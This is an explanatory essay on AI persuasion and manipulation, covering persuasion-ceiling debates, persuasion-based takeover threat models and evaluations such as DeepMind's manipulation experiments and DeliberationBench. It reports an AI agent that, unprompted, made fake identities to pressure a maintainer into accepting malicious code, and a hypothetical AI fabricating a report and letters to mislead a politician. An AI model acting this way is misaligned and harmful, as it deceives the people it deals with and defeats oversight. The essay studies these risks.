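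Sometimes an AI needs to persuade only one person. The British AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity test that staff ran 122 times in July 2026, giving AI agents access to the open internet and switching off some safety filters. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) quotes the institute's account of the most serious case, in which an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. Although nobody had told it to deceive people, the agent created fake online identities and used them to press the project's maintainer, who approves changes, to accept the code.

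This is evidence of propensity, because it shows what an agent tried without instructions. A single attempt is weak evidence of how often such pressure works. But the maintainer is much less protected than the average voter. Reading proposals from strangers is part of the job, so the agent doesn't have to look for someone who will listen, and it needs only one approval. The maintainer is in a similar position to the gatekeeper in the AI-box experiment, except that this AI can bring its own crowd of supporters.

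Average effects can hide this kind of risk. Suppose an AI approaches 1,000 maintainers and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving in, independently of the others. The chance that at least one gives in is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.63

or 63%, even though 999 out of 1,000 would be expected to refuse.

### Three explanations

Tadepalli thinks that persuasion in studies doesn't carry over to ordinary life. Participants have agreed to listen, probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly and treat the AI as a trustworthy source, all of which he says makes persuasion easier. As evidence he cites the 2026 midterms, in which campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts. Republicans did about 90% of the spending and lost badly, and polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points.

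The election result is weak evidence, though. Polls can be wrong for many reasons, and the Republicans might have done even worse without the adverts. Adverts are also one-way, and Tomaino found that people's tendency to argue less with an AI gave the AI no advantage when they received a message they couldn't answer. The text-message campaign, which let people reply, is a better test, but it mainly shows that few did.

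Simon puts more weight on attention. He accepts that AI can persuade people who listen, and calls that the easy part. He thinks getting people's attention is hard, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. This explanation fits the 73 people on Facebook well. It fits the eight-week experiment less well, because even the people who heard the covert argument changed their views only slightly, though they heard only a passing remark, not a full conversation.

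Linch defines persuasion more broadly, to include attracting attention, building relationships and changing what people think others believe. By that standard, he puts current AI somewhere between an ordinary person and a typical professional such as a salesperson or diplomat. Part of his disagreement with Simon is therefore about what counts as persuasive skill. Keeping a stranger from closing the door is part of a canvasser's skill, so an AI that nobody answers may be less skilled at persuasion.

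Linch also suspects that neither experiments nor real campaigns have yet shown the full persuasive ability of current models. One reason is that OpenAI's raters placed GPT-4o's written arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones, while the same model reached the 98th on the real forum. But these percentiles measure different things. Chen and colleagues point out that raters' judgments of a message's persuasiveness are rarely a good guide to how many minds it changes.

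The three explanations make different predictions, although more than one could be partly right.

| What researchers could try | If persuasion fails outside studies | If attention is the limit | If people are not yet using AI well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a full, one-sided answer to people who raise a topic themselves | A small effect | An effect close to the laboratory one | A larger effect with a better-trained AI |
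| Double the number of people who have a full conversation | Little change in public opinion | About twice the change in public opinion | More change, depending on the AI's skill |
| Keep the budget the same but use a better AI | Little change | Few extra listeners | More people reply, stay and change their minds |

The eight-week experiment came close to the first of these tests, but its assistant made brief remarks instead of giving full answers. A repeat could focus on people who ask about a policy unprompted and who have agreed beforehand to join a study that might try to persuade them. For the last test, a campaign could randomly assign voters to an older or a newer model, then compare how many reply, how far their opinions move and, from public records, how many vote.

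Voting records show whether someone voted, but not for whom. Researchers could test whether AI changes an election result by running a chatbot campaign in randomly chosen districts and comparing their official vote counts with those of the other districts. The comparison would also include the chatbot's influence on people who never talked with it but heard its arguments from a neighbour.

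## How far beyond the best human persuaders an AI could go

Almost all the evidence so far comes from AI systems not built specifically to persuade. Later systems could be much better at it, and people who argue about how much better often confuse three claims. The most modest is that AI beats skilled humans at a narrow task. It already does in typed conversations about policy, where Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI moved opinions 4 to 5 points further than elite debaters did. A bolder claim is that AI could surpass the best humans at many kinds of persuasion, including diplomacy and founding a movement, and the boldest is that it could make anyone do anything.

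Proving the modest claim gives little support to the bolder ones, because a champion debater may be a poor diplomat, and even a brilliant diplomat can't persuade a country to surrender itself. The other claims could still be true if the boldest is false, though sceptics sometimes argue as if they couldn't.

Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, calls an AI superhuman only if it is clearly better than the best humans in several important ways. His examples include an AI much better than Bill Clinton at politics, or than the Chinese premier Zhou Enlai at diplomacy. He rates mid-2026 AI between professionals and the very best humans in experiments, but lower in the wider world, partly because industries that depend on persuasion seem to have adopted AI no faster than other office work, while programmers adopted it very quickly. If AI could already do much of a salesperson's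 job at a professional level, sales departments should have adopted it at a pace closer to that of software teams.

A ladder of persuasive power from 2026 divides the range more finely.

| Level | What the AI could do |
|---|---|
| 1. Subhuman | Explain a well-supported idea convincingly, but sell less than a reasonably good salesman |
| 2. Ordinary human | Persuade as well as the best salesman at a local car dealer, or a relative who really wants something |
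| 3. Charismatic leader | Get some people to devote their lives to a cause they would never have chosen |
| 4a. Many leaders at once | Do this to a great many people, with a different approach for each and one goal for all |
| 4b. Hypnotic | Get people to do some things they would normally never do, by means that seem incomprehensible |
| 5. Complete control | Make a person do anything a human body can do |

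The ladder's author thinks AI has already reached the first level and would be surprised if anything above 4a were possible.

### Charismatic leaders and their luck

The best argument that an AI could reach level 3 is that humans have already reached it. An AI would also have an advantage those humans lacked, because many people already consult AI about their decisions. If an AI ran a company or a government very well, it could win a following without much skill at persuasion.

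But it's hard to tell how much famous leaders owed to skill. Rasputin had great influence over the last Tsar and Tsarina of Russia, who were desperate for someone to heal their son's haemophilia. Less vulnerable people saw his influence and murdered him. Even Hitler's speeches may have won fewer votes than most people assume. Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, estimated the speeches' effect on five national elections between 1927 and 1933 and found it negligible. The exception, according to The Forward's *Hitler's Speeches May Not Have Helped Nazis Ascend to Power*, was the 1932 presidential run-off, which followed an unusually short, intense and one-sided campaign. Most experiments on AI persuasion are also short, intense and one-sided.

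The study looked for local effects, so it could have missed influence that spread nationwide through newspapers or through organisers whom Hitler won over in person. Still, it gives us reason not to infer a leader's power to persuade from his success.

The blogger nostalgebraist doubted that an AI could do much better than the most successful cult leaders. It might become another L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, but perhaps nobody could create a cult that attracts people who dislike cults. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied that the most extreme case anyone has seen is seldom the most extreme case possible. Socrates, for example, might have thought that nothing could be colder than an Athenian winter. Alexander also denied that Hubbard was the most successful example, because people stop calling a movement a cult once it gets big enough. Hitler joined a party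 of 55 members and was dictator of Germany within about 14 years. Muhammad, whom Alexander calls a genius at creating movements and not evil or manipulative, started by converting his own family and ruled Arabia by the time he died.

Alexander is right that the human record needn't be the limit, but we can't infer from this how far beyond it an AI could go. Athens is one city, whereas billions of people have tried to persuade one another over thousands of years. His examples also mix persuasion with organisation and armies. Even *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay predicting that AI will be dangerously persuasive, concedes that converts are hard to get and that religions have mostly grown in other ways, such as through births and conquest. But every leader in history had one body and had to sleep, so we can't learn much from their record about a speaker without those limits.

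### Many copies and rehearsed conversations

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI 92 Behind the Curve*, calls it absurd to think that humans are near the limit of persuasive ability. He imagines an AI that imitates the best human persuaders but also notices every signal the listener gives, has unlimited time to think, draws on a huge store of knowledge, rehearses the conversation with simulated people and never makes a stupid or emotional mistake. He leaves open how soon such an AI might arrive.

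Today's AI already has some of these advantages, such as wide knowledge and never losing its temper. But when Hackenburg and colleagues slowed it down and shortened its replies, it only tied with coached debaters. So far, these advantages have let AI write more than an expert can, but they haven't made its words more persuasive. It might do better if it gained the advantages on the list that it still lacks.

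Imitating the best persuaders could be very powerful if different people fall for different ones. Suppose 20 great persuaders can each win over a tenth of the public. If who falls for one has nothing to do with who falls for another, an AI that could play all 20 would have an approach that works on

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88

or 88% of people. If the same tenth falls for all 20, the figure stays at 10%. The AI would also have to work out which approach suits which listener. In the 2025 experiments, a short personal profile added less than one point to the AI's effect, and the ladder's author doubts that people differ enough for much more than 100 versions of a message to help.

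Rehearsal would let an AI write many drafts, try each on a simulated listener and send the one that does best. If the drafts' true effects follow a bell curve, the average gain over sending a random draft is

gain = r × s × m

Here r is the correlation between the simulated and real effects, s is the standard deviation of the drafts' real effects, and m is how far above average the best of that many drafts usually falls, in standard deviations. The table uses an assumed s of 2 points. An r of 0.4 is about what AI models achieved when Shen and colleagues asked them to predict changes in belief, which is a somewhat different task.

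| Number of drafts | m | Gain with r = 0.4, in points | Gain with a perfect simulation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.63 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.6 | 6.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 3.9 | 9.7 |

Going from 12 drafts to a million only triples the gain, which also depends on s. If most competent messages work about equally well, the best of a million is hardly better than the first. People who expect a low ceiling are in effect assuming this. The bell curve is also an assumption, and a rare message could work far better than the rest.

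An accurate simulation would need a lot of practice on real people. Feedback on persuasion is slow and noisy, whereas a chess program finds out at once whether it has won. If individual changes of opinion have a standard deviation of 15 points, it takes about 3,500 people per message to tell reliably that one message works 1 point better than another. No orator could run that test, but a company with a billion users could run it many times a day. A company that trained its AI to sell things could use purchases as the score. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* raises a different doubt, that AI may surpass us at mathematics long before it does at persuasion, because human minds evolved partly to persuade one another but not to do advanced mathematics.

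The argument for level 4a is that once an AI can persuade one person as well as a great leader can, its many copies could do the same with millions of people and steer them all towards one goal. But the AI would first need access to those people, which a confined AI lacks. Advertisers, political parties and religions already tailor their messages to different groups, so tailoring them further may add little.

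### Hypnosis and complete control

The economist Bryan Caplan is confident that not even the greatest intelligence in the universe could find ten words that would make him kill himself. "Words don't work that way," he says. His confidence resembles that of the gatekeepers who couldn't imagine losing the AI-box experiment. He is surely right about ten words, but he would have less reason to be so confident about ten months of conversation.

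A better argument for his view than his own confidence is that intelligence may not make up for how little a speaker can learn about a listener's brain, or send into it, through text or sound. Similarly, a chess program far stronger than any human would still lose to a mediocre player if it had only half its pieces. Two computers can show the same picture while one runs Windows and the other Linux, and an attack that works on one will usually fail on the other. Someone who sees only the screen can't tell which attack to use and has to rely on cruder methods, as a persuader might by offering the listener a million pounds.

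The argument for level 4b is that people sometimes act out of character, and an AI with enough data might learn to make them do so reliably. Stage hypnotists seem to offer a starting point, though hypnosis works only on suggestible people in the right setting and apparently can't make them harm themselves or others, and its subjects may just be playing along. A slightly better technique needn't achieve much more, just as a salesman who can sell a car to someone who wants one isn't close to being able to sell it to someone who doesn't.

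Complete control might be possible in principle, because any action a person can take must correspond to some state of their brain, and some input might produce that state. Researchers have triggered seizures in rats by making certain neurons sensitive to light and then shining light on the exposed brain, but that is very different from talking to someone, and a seizure is a much cruder result than getting a person to pick up a chosen object. People can also craft harmless-looking inputs that make an AI model give a particular answer, but this is easiest with a copy of the model to experiment on, and nobody has a copy of Maria's brain. Even with one, tiny errors might soon ruin predictions of her behaviour, as they do with weather forecasts. Nothing in the experiments on persuasion suggests that level 5 is possible.

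### Persuasion by good offers

An AI might surpass the best human persuaders without any special power over minds. *Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) argues that the easiest way to get people to do something is to find an action that is in their interest and show them true evidence of it. A very intelligent AI could be superhumanly good at finding actions that benefit both the listener and itself. Binder calls this a lower bound, because the AI would be at least this persuasive even if trickery added nothing.

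Suppose the baker on Maria's street opposes the closure because his van has to unload there at half past eight. The church behind the bakery has an empty yard, and its lunch club needs bread. An AI that knows all this suggests that he give the church his spare loaves in return for unloading in its yard. The baker drops his objection, and nobody has deceived him.

Binder's main example is Lyndon Johnson, who led the Democrats in the US Senate before he became president. The post had almost no formal power, and the two previous leaders had lost their seats. Johnson persuaded senators to swap places on committees, treating all 203 committee seats as possible trades. He learned who needed campaign money, who needed a bill to pass and who only needed to be seen voting for it. Many senators disliked and distrusted him, but he got them what they wanted. The 96 senators could form 4,560 different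 pairs and 142,880 different groups of three. A computer that knew what every senator wanted could consider all of these combinations, which is more than one person could do.

Johnson also harassed senators, and they knew that his favours might stop if they displeased him. Because he used this pressure, his career isn't a pure example of rational persuasion. The lower bound also depends on how many good deals exist, since no offer will move someone who wants nothing the AI can provide. And a deal may change what people do without changing what they believe or value. The baker, for example, stops opposing the closure without caring more about children's safety.

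A 2025 stunt suggests that offers can succeed where talk fails. The writer of a newsletter for Manifold, a play-money forecasting site, opened a market on whether users could persuade the writer to settle it as "yes", and promised to try very hard to settle it as "no". Users tried bad ratings, cat pictures and a threat to cut off some toes. The writer had privately put the chance of holding out at 80%, but gave in at the end of the month. By then users had donated or pledged about $4,000 to charity, and one had made a bet with his son on the result. The rules of the AI-box experiment forbid real bribes, so its games couldn't test this kind of influence.

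Deals with an AI can benefit each person who accepts one and still leave everyone worse off if everyone accepts. Say 10,000 people can each gain 10 points of wellbeing from a deal, but every deal gives the AI a little more power, which lowers each person's wellbeing by 0.002 points. Anyone who refuses gives up 10 points to avoid losing 0.002, so they all accept. Each person then gains 10 points but loses 10,000 × 0.002 = 20, and ends up 10 points worse off. This is outcome harm without process harm, because nobody's reasoning has suffered.

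Competition between AIs might help, because each would have to offer better terms, and people could use their own AI to compare the offers. Binder worries that the most capable AI would find the best deals and use what it gained to pull further ahead.

### When a small advantage is enough

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that if an AI has given excellent advice for years, its users have every reason to believe the next thing it tells them, so it is wrong to picture a persuasive AI as a salesman. In the essay's example, a politician once dismissed an AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill, and emergency repairs later cost the state $40 million. Now the AI tells her that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining her. Her chief of staff has noticed that the adviser is often away, his advice has been poor according to a think-tank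 report, and constituents are writing letters to demand what he told her to ignore. But the AI made up the report and some of the letters, and when she asks for the case against its claim, it gives her the weakest arguments.

Suppose a listener starts with odds of 1 to 20 that a claim is true, then hears six sources support it, each twice as likely to do so if the claim is true as if it is false. If she treats the sources as independent, her odds rise by a factor of 2⁶ = 64, and she becomes 76% sure. If all six trace back to the same AI, they should count as one source at most, and she should be no more than 9% sure.

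A commenter on the essay replied that misaligned advisers are an old problem. Human experts often exaggerate the threats in their own field or have political biases, and politicians trust them too much or too little, but this hasn't destroyed democracies. The commenter expected AI advisers to cause similar trouble unless events became so hard to follow that leaders had to defer to the AIs on nearly everything. The author answered that an AI would be more like an adviser and an executive assistant combined. It would summarise what a politician reads, and it could influence many other politicians at once, which a biased human expert can't easily do.

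The commenter accepted that leaders would be strongly tempted to defer to a sufficiently capable AI, but thought it odd to call this persuasion, since the AI would win trust by being competent. Using that trust to change what people believe is still persuasion in the sense used here. But if the trust comes from competence, a test of how well an AI argues with strangers wouldn't detect this danger.

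*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* points out that an AI could also gain power through human helpers. It might back several ambitious politicians and drop the ones who fail, or win over the head of an AI company, whose models write code that runs almost everywhere. To the objection that societies, unlike software, notice new tricks and push back, the essay argues that dictators have taken over countries anyway, and that an AI could wait for a crisis, as Lenin did. But most people with such ambitions fail, as the essay admits, so the few who succeeded don't show that anyone can do it reliably.

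One commenter imagined a likeable AI of ordinary intelligence that brings together talented people who would never otherwise have cooperated. The commenter added that the engineers and security experts such an AI would need seem less likely than others to get attached to a chatbot. But in 2023 an engineer did fall in love with a chatbot character.

### Forecasts from 2020, 2023 and 2026

In 2020, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described several AI "persuasion tools" that might become powerful before AI matched humans in general ability. They included feeds that choose what people see, chatbots that learn to keep users engaged, and coaches that tell a person what to say to someone else. He expected the tools to advance slowly and defences to improve, but society to become somewhat worse at finding the truth. He gave a 5% chance that this problem mattered more than the usual worries about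 AI alignment, the task of making AI systems do what people intend.

Kokotajlo thought even small improvements could matter, such as getting each believer to pass an idea on to 10% more people. If each person who picks up an idea passes it on to one other on average, the number of new believers stays the same each round, but if each passes it on to 1.1 others, the number is 1.1²⁰ = 6.7 times as large after 20 rounds. If each passes it on to only 0.5 others, a 10% improvement raises that to 0.55, and the idea still dies out.

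Some of these predictions have held up well. Chatbots became good and popular. He also worried more about selective reporting than about fake news, which fits the later finding that AI can mislead people with mostly true statements. He thought the coaches might learn from millions of conversations which approach works on which kind of person. Personal profiles had only a small effect in experiments, which counts against that, though the experiments used much less data than he had in mind. He also expected fewer and stronger ideologies, but nobody seems to have measured whether that has happened.

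In an October 2023 post that Tadepalli quotes, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a bolder forecast. He expected AI to surpass humans at persuasion long before it surpassed them in general intelligence, and thought this might have very strange results. If beating experts in a typed conversation counts as superhuman persuasion, he was right. By Linch's definition, it hasn't happened yet, and the weak effects outside experiments make it hard to argue that it has. There have been strange results, including users who believed that their chatbots were conscious, but these didn't require an AI more persuasive than the best humans.

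Linch, writing in December 2026, gives a five-step argument for worrying about AI persuasion. AI is already within the human range at persuasion. It could become far more persuasive than the best humans, and fairly likely will soon. Such an AI would be central to many of the earliest and most likely ways for AI to take power from humans. Even without a takeover, it could leave people with false beliefs, or fix in place preferences they would have rejected after more thought. Linch concludes that people should do much more to prevent and counter such persuasion.

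The experiments support the first step well, but the second depends on unsettled arguments about the ceiling on persuasion. Harm without a takeover depends less on those arguments, because Linch thinks an AI that only equalled the best human persuaders could also be catastrophic. A democracy can cope with a few people with Clinton's skill, but nobody knows how it would cope with millions of copies of an AI that had it.

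Linch describes the article as an early attempt that doesn't fully represent his views. He wrote most of it before the evaluation group METR reported in November 2026 that AI research at Anthropic was speeding up. He now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to come before fully automated AI research, and leans towards making a pause in AI development a higher priority. The order matters because an AI that had already automated research might have many other ways to gain power and would then have less need to persuade anyone.

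## How to test an AI for manipulation

Before releasing a new model, a company would like to know whether the model is dangerously good at changing people's minds. It needs to measure propensity, which is how often the model tries to manipulate people, and efficacy, which is how much it changes what they believe or do. Google DeepMind measured both for its model Gemini 3 Pro. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, covering public policy, finance and health.

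### A hidden goal and three groups

Suppose Maria takes part in the British finance experiment, thinking she is trying out a new investment platform. She reads about two funds, one that follows 500 large companies and a riskier one that invests in young firms working on robots and space travel. She then says how she would divide £1,000 between them to make the most profit over five years, with £600 going into the riskier fund.

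A random draw decides which fund the experiment will promote to her, for example the safe one. Another draw puts her into one of three groups. In the control group, she turns over six cards with arguments for the safe fund. In the other two, she chats with Gemini for at least five turns, and Gemini has the hidden goal of getting her to choose the safe fund. In the explicit steering group, Gemini's instructions list specific manipulative cues for it to use. In the non-explicit steering group, they include only the goal and a rule against inventing information or deceiving her.

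Maria then divides the money again. If more than half goes to the safe fund, the researchers count her as having changed sides. If she had preferred the safe fund from the start, they would instead have checked whether she moved at least half of the remaining money into it. These cut-offs are easy to understand but lose information. Going from 51% in the risky fund to 49% counts as changing sides, but going from 90% to 55% doesn't.

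The researchers then test Maria's behaviour. They offer her a talk with a professional adviser about using her strategy with her own savings. They also give her an extra £1 to keep or invest in her strategy, where it might double, stay the same or halve. In the policy experiments, people could sign a petition and donate part of a £3 bonus to a campaign group. In the health experiments, they chose between two food supplements, and could consult a health adviser or give up part of their bonus for a few days' supply.

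The table shows percentages calculated from the researchers' counts. The rows on changing sides include only people who initially disagreed with the goal.

| Outcome | Cards | AI given only the goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
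| Finance: invested the extra money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: paid for the supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The AI's advantage over the cards was largest in finance, where it also clearly changed what people did with their money. In policy, the increase in donations could be due to chance, but more people signed the petition with the two AIs (39% and 40%) than with the cards (34%). In health, neither AI had a detectable effect on behaviour.

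*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), DeepMind's public summary of the study, reports that the AI was least effective on health, but this is true only relative to the cards used as the control. When the AI had instructions to manipulate, more people changed sides about supplements than about policies. The health cards were more persuasive than the others, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews from people who had tried the supplements. Health might not have come last if the control had been a neutral chat. But the raw percentages don't prove that the AI was more effective on health than on policy, because people may give up a preference between two supplements they have just heard of more easily than a political opinion.

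The health AI that was given only a goal was surprisingly weak. Among people who already leaned towards its position, 50% ended with a much stronger preference, compared with 58% of those who read the cards instead. Participants found the AI repetitive and not very knowledgeable. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that Gemini's safety training on health made it stick closely to the information in its instructions, which made the conversation dull.

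Results also differed by country. Of 24 comparisons between India and either Britain or the United States, 22 showed a difference in outcomes, while most comparisons between Britain and the United States showed none. Indian participants were more willing to take action in the policy and health experiments, even though their existing beliefs strengthened less often. However, these comparisons combine people who read the cards with people who talked to the AI, so they show that the countries respond differently to one-sided information, but not that the AI's advantage over the cards varied by country. The policies also differed, with farm subsidies among the topics in India and high-speed rail among those in Britain. Even so, a company that had tested its model only on Americans would have little basis for predicting its effect on Indians.

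### Counting the attempts

To measure propensity, the researchers chose eight manipulative cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- blaming or maligning an out-group
- casting doubt on the people and institutions around someone
- casting doubt on someone's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

A second language model checked all the AI's replies in the policy conversations for manipulative cues. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when the AI had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when the AI had only a goal. The most common cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and maligning an out-group.

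A rate per reply makes manipulation seem rarer than it is for the person in the conversation. If cues occurred independently, the chance of meeting at least one in five replies would be

1 − (1 − 0.088)⁵ = 0.37

or 37% with the AI that had only a goal, and 84% with the one told to manipulate. Cues probably cluster in certain conversations, so the true shares would be lower than these, but still well above the rates per reply.

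The judge model agreed with outside experts on about 95% of clear examples, but with human raters on only 57% of difficult cases. The experts agreed slightly more with the judge than with ordinary people, but their agreement with the judge was only 0.15, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. So the exact figure of 30.3% deserves little trust. The gap between 30% and 9% is more believable, because the same judge rated both sets of replies.

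The list of cues also leaves out flattery, ordinary false claims and the selective use of true facts. An AI could tell Maria that collisions outside the school had doubled, without mentioning that they had gone from one to two, and still get a perfect score.

The AI told to manipulate used cues more than three times as often as the AI given only a goal, yet it got only slightly more people to change sides on policy, and the difference could be due to chance. In finance and health, it did better on some measures. For instance, 55% of people changed sides on supplements, compared with 41% for the second AI. But the researchers didn't count cues in those conversations, because they had checked the judge only on policy. Also, only the second AI was told not to deceive, so the first AI's extra success might have come from invented facts.

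The results varied by cue. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on their sources of information. No cue had a detectable relation to what people did. These are only correlations, and the AI may have appealed to guilt because someone was already resisting. To find out what a cue does, researchers would have to randomly assign it to conversations.

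Frequent manipulative cues don't reliably mean success, so a model with a low propensity score may still be persuasive. A company could train its model to avoid all eight cues and find that it changed just as many minds. A low efficacy score doesn't rule out harm either, because attempted manipulation is a process harm even when it fails.

### Fixed questions and simulated listeners

Experiments with thousands of people are slow and expensive, and a company may release several models a year. The cheapest alternative is to ask each model a fixed set of questions and score its replies. Akbulut and colleagues list several of these question sets, including DarkBench, which tests for flattery and tricks that keep people chatting, and PersuSafety, which tests whether a model refuses unethical persuasion tasks.

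Such a test is easy to repeat, so it is useful for checking whether a new version of a model behaves worse than the last. But it can measure only a model's propensity to manipulate. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk from the British AI Security Institute, points out that the effect of an argument depends on who reads it, what they already thought and the context. The institute has run randomised experiments with almost 100,000 people and considers such experiments the gold standard.

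A second AI can play the listener, which at least gives the persuader someone to answer. DeepMind also tried this, with simulated listeners who knew either a lot or a little about the topic and were inclined either to accept the AI's suggestions or to challenge them. Gemini used far more manipulative cues with them than with people. With the simulated listeners, 64.5% of its replies contained a manipulative cue when it was instructed to manipulate, 22.3% when it was given only a goal, and 1.9% when it was instructed just to help the listener decide.

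The simulation therefore ranked the two kinds of instruction correctly, but both rates were more than twice those found with people. One reason may be that simulated listeners talk differently from people. Another is that the researchers could push the model harder when nobody would be exposed to the results.

Simulated listeners are much less reliable for measuring efficacy. Earlier research had found that models are poor at predicting how far a conversation will change someone's belief. Moore and colleagues, whose human participants had argued with GPT-5, gave simulated listeners a test that any sensible person would pass. In some conversations, GPT-5 argued its case as usual. In others, a simple program took its place and repeated one sentence every turn, saying either that the claim was true or that it was false.

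When an ordinary language model played the listener, the repeated sentence changed its belief by about 8 points more on a 100-point scale than GPT-5 did. In one conversation about internet censorship, GPT-5's arguments moved the listener's belief by less than a point, while repetition moved it by 89 points. The repeating program came second when the researchers ranked it with five leading AI models by how well they persuaded this listener.

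They then built a listener that tracks several connected beliefs. For example, if the topic is whether social media makes people stupid, the listener also has a belief about whether short videos reduce attention span. When the persuader writes a message, a language model splits it into claims and identifies which beliefs each claim bears on. The listener raises or lowers those beliefs a little, and the links between beliefs carry the change over to the main question. Finally, a language model writes a reply that fits the new beliefs.

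With this listener, the repeating program came last, as it should. An AI judge also gave the listener's behaviour 81 out of 100 for being human-like, compared with 80 for real people and 65 for the ordinary simulated listener. But when the researchers compared all the simulated listeners with particular people who had started from similar beliefs, the new one was only very slightly more accurate than the others. It is a better simulation mainly because it avoids an absurd mistake, and we don't yet know whether it can correctly rank persuaders that are all competent.

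### The Shanghai experiments

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has also tested persuasion on AI listeners. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), its researchers had one model play an influencer and another play a voter. The influencer tried to reverse the voter's attitude on a controversial topic in one experiment and to steer the voter's decision on a public question in the other. In a later edition of the report, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated both experiments with ten newer models as the influencer.

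The success rates were between 82% and 99% for attitudes and between 65% and 94% for votes. In DeepMind's experiments with people, at most 65% changed sides. But success was easier in the Shanghai attitude experiment, where any movement in the intended direction counted. Which models looked most dangerous also depended on whether attitudes or votes were measured. ByteDance's Doubao had the lowest success rate of the ten models on attitudes and the highest on votes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 tied for first on attitudes and came seventh on votes.

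The researchers think the listeners were too agreeable, because companies train chatbots to please users. To correct this, the Shanghai team trained two listeners on 9,566 records of human behaviour and rewarded them for keeping to strongly held positions. The average change of opinion fell by about 60% in the smaller listener and by about half in the larger one.

The persuaders' measured power changed a lot, although the persuaders themselves were the same. Their ranking also changed. OpenAI's o4-mini had the smallest effect of eight persuaders on the smaller listener before the training, and the third largest afterwards. It isn't clear that the trained listener is closer to a human, because a model can be too hard to persuade as well as too easy. A test with only one listener would not have revealed the problem.

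Because the experiments test obliging AI listeners, they are better evidence about a different danger, which is that an AI could influence a person by persuading her AI assistant. If Maria's assistant reads her messages and recommends how she should vote on the street closure, a campaigner's AI might persuade the assistant more easily than it could persuade her.

### Comparing an AI with public deliberation

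It is hard to separate good influence from bad with any of these tests. If an AI moves Maria 8 points towards closing the street, it may have informed or misled her, and checking its facts doesn't always show which.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares an AI's influence on people's opinions with that of a deliberative poll, which avoids having to judge which opinion is right. The political scientist James Fishkin developed this kind of poll in the 1980s. The organisers ask a random sample of citizens for their opinions, give them balanced briefing material, have them discuss the issues in small groups and let them question experts who disagree with one another. Then they ask for the opinions again. The change suggests what the public would think if it had time to consider the question properly.

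Suppose a deliberative poll about school streets moved people 6 points towards closing them. If a chat with an AI moves people 5 points the same way, that is some reason to think its influence is benign. If it moves them 10 points the other way, someone should find out why.

The researchers tried this with 4,088 Americans, 65 policy proposals and six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. The proposals came from four earlier deliberative polls on taxes and benefits, elections, climate policy and chatbots. A quarter of the participants chatted about travel instead, as a control. The models acted as discussion partners and had no instructions to persuade anyone. Conversations on the proposals lasted ten minutes on average.

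Across the proposals, opinions tended to move in the same direction as they had in the deliberative polls. There was no sign of this among people who had talked about travel. The six models had very similar effects, although participants liked some much more than others.

The deliberative polls had narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but the chats left it about the same. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, though they didn't test this. A simpler possibility is that only the polls had people meet their opponents face to face.

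DeliberationBench would catch an AI that steadily pushed people towards one party, or towards rules that suited the company that made it, if someone looked at each proposal separately. A good overall match could hide one proposal on which the AI pushed the wrong way. But the method compares only the opinions people end up with, so an AI would pass if it frightened them into the conclusion that a deliberative poll would have reached. The researchers accept that similar changes may have different causes, and advise against training models to score well on the test.

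A mismatch can also occur without manipulation, for example if the AI has information the experts at the poll lacked. The researchers left out immigration because the facts had changed so much since the last poll. Deliberative polls are expensive, and few towns will hold one about a particular street.

### Testing a spectacle

Each of these tests involves one listener at a time, and nearly all use only text. King writes that DeepMind plans to test sound, images, video and AI agents next. Adding a video to a chat would be fairly simple, but testing a play, a rally or a fake crowd is much harder because people in an audience influence one another.

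Suppose an AI writes a play in favour of closing streets outside schools, and researchers want to know how it affects an audience. They have to assign whole audiences at random, because people in the same hall would see and hear each other's reactions even if half of them listened to a different script on headphones. They might hire 20 village halls and put on the AI's play in ten of them and a play about something else in the others, much as the Rwandan experiment compared two radio soap operas.

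The cost is that 50 people in one hall tell researchers less than 50 people who each saw the play separately. If one actor forgets his lines, or someone at the front starts to clap, the whole hall is affected. Statisticians describe this with the within-group correlation, written ρ, which is the share of all the variation in people's answers that comes from differences between groups. The design effect is the factor by which it inflates the number of people needed:

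design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of people in each group. With audiences of 50 and a correlation of 0.05,

design effect = 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45

and 1,000 people give only as much information as 1,000 / 3.45, or about 290, separate people.

| People per audience | Number of audiences | Design effect | 1,000 people are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.45 | 690 |
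| 50 | 20 | 3.45 | 290 |
| 200 | 5 | 10.95 | 91 |

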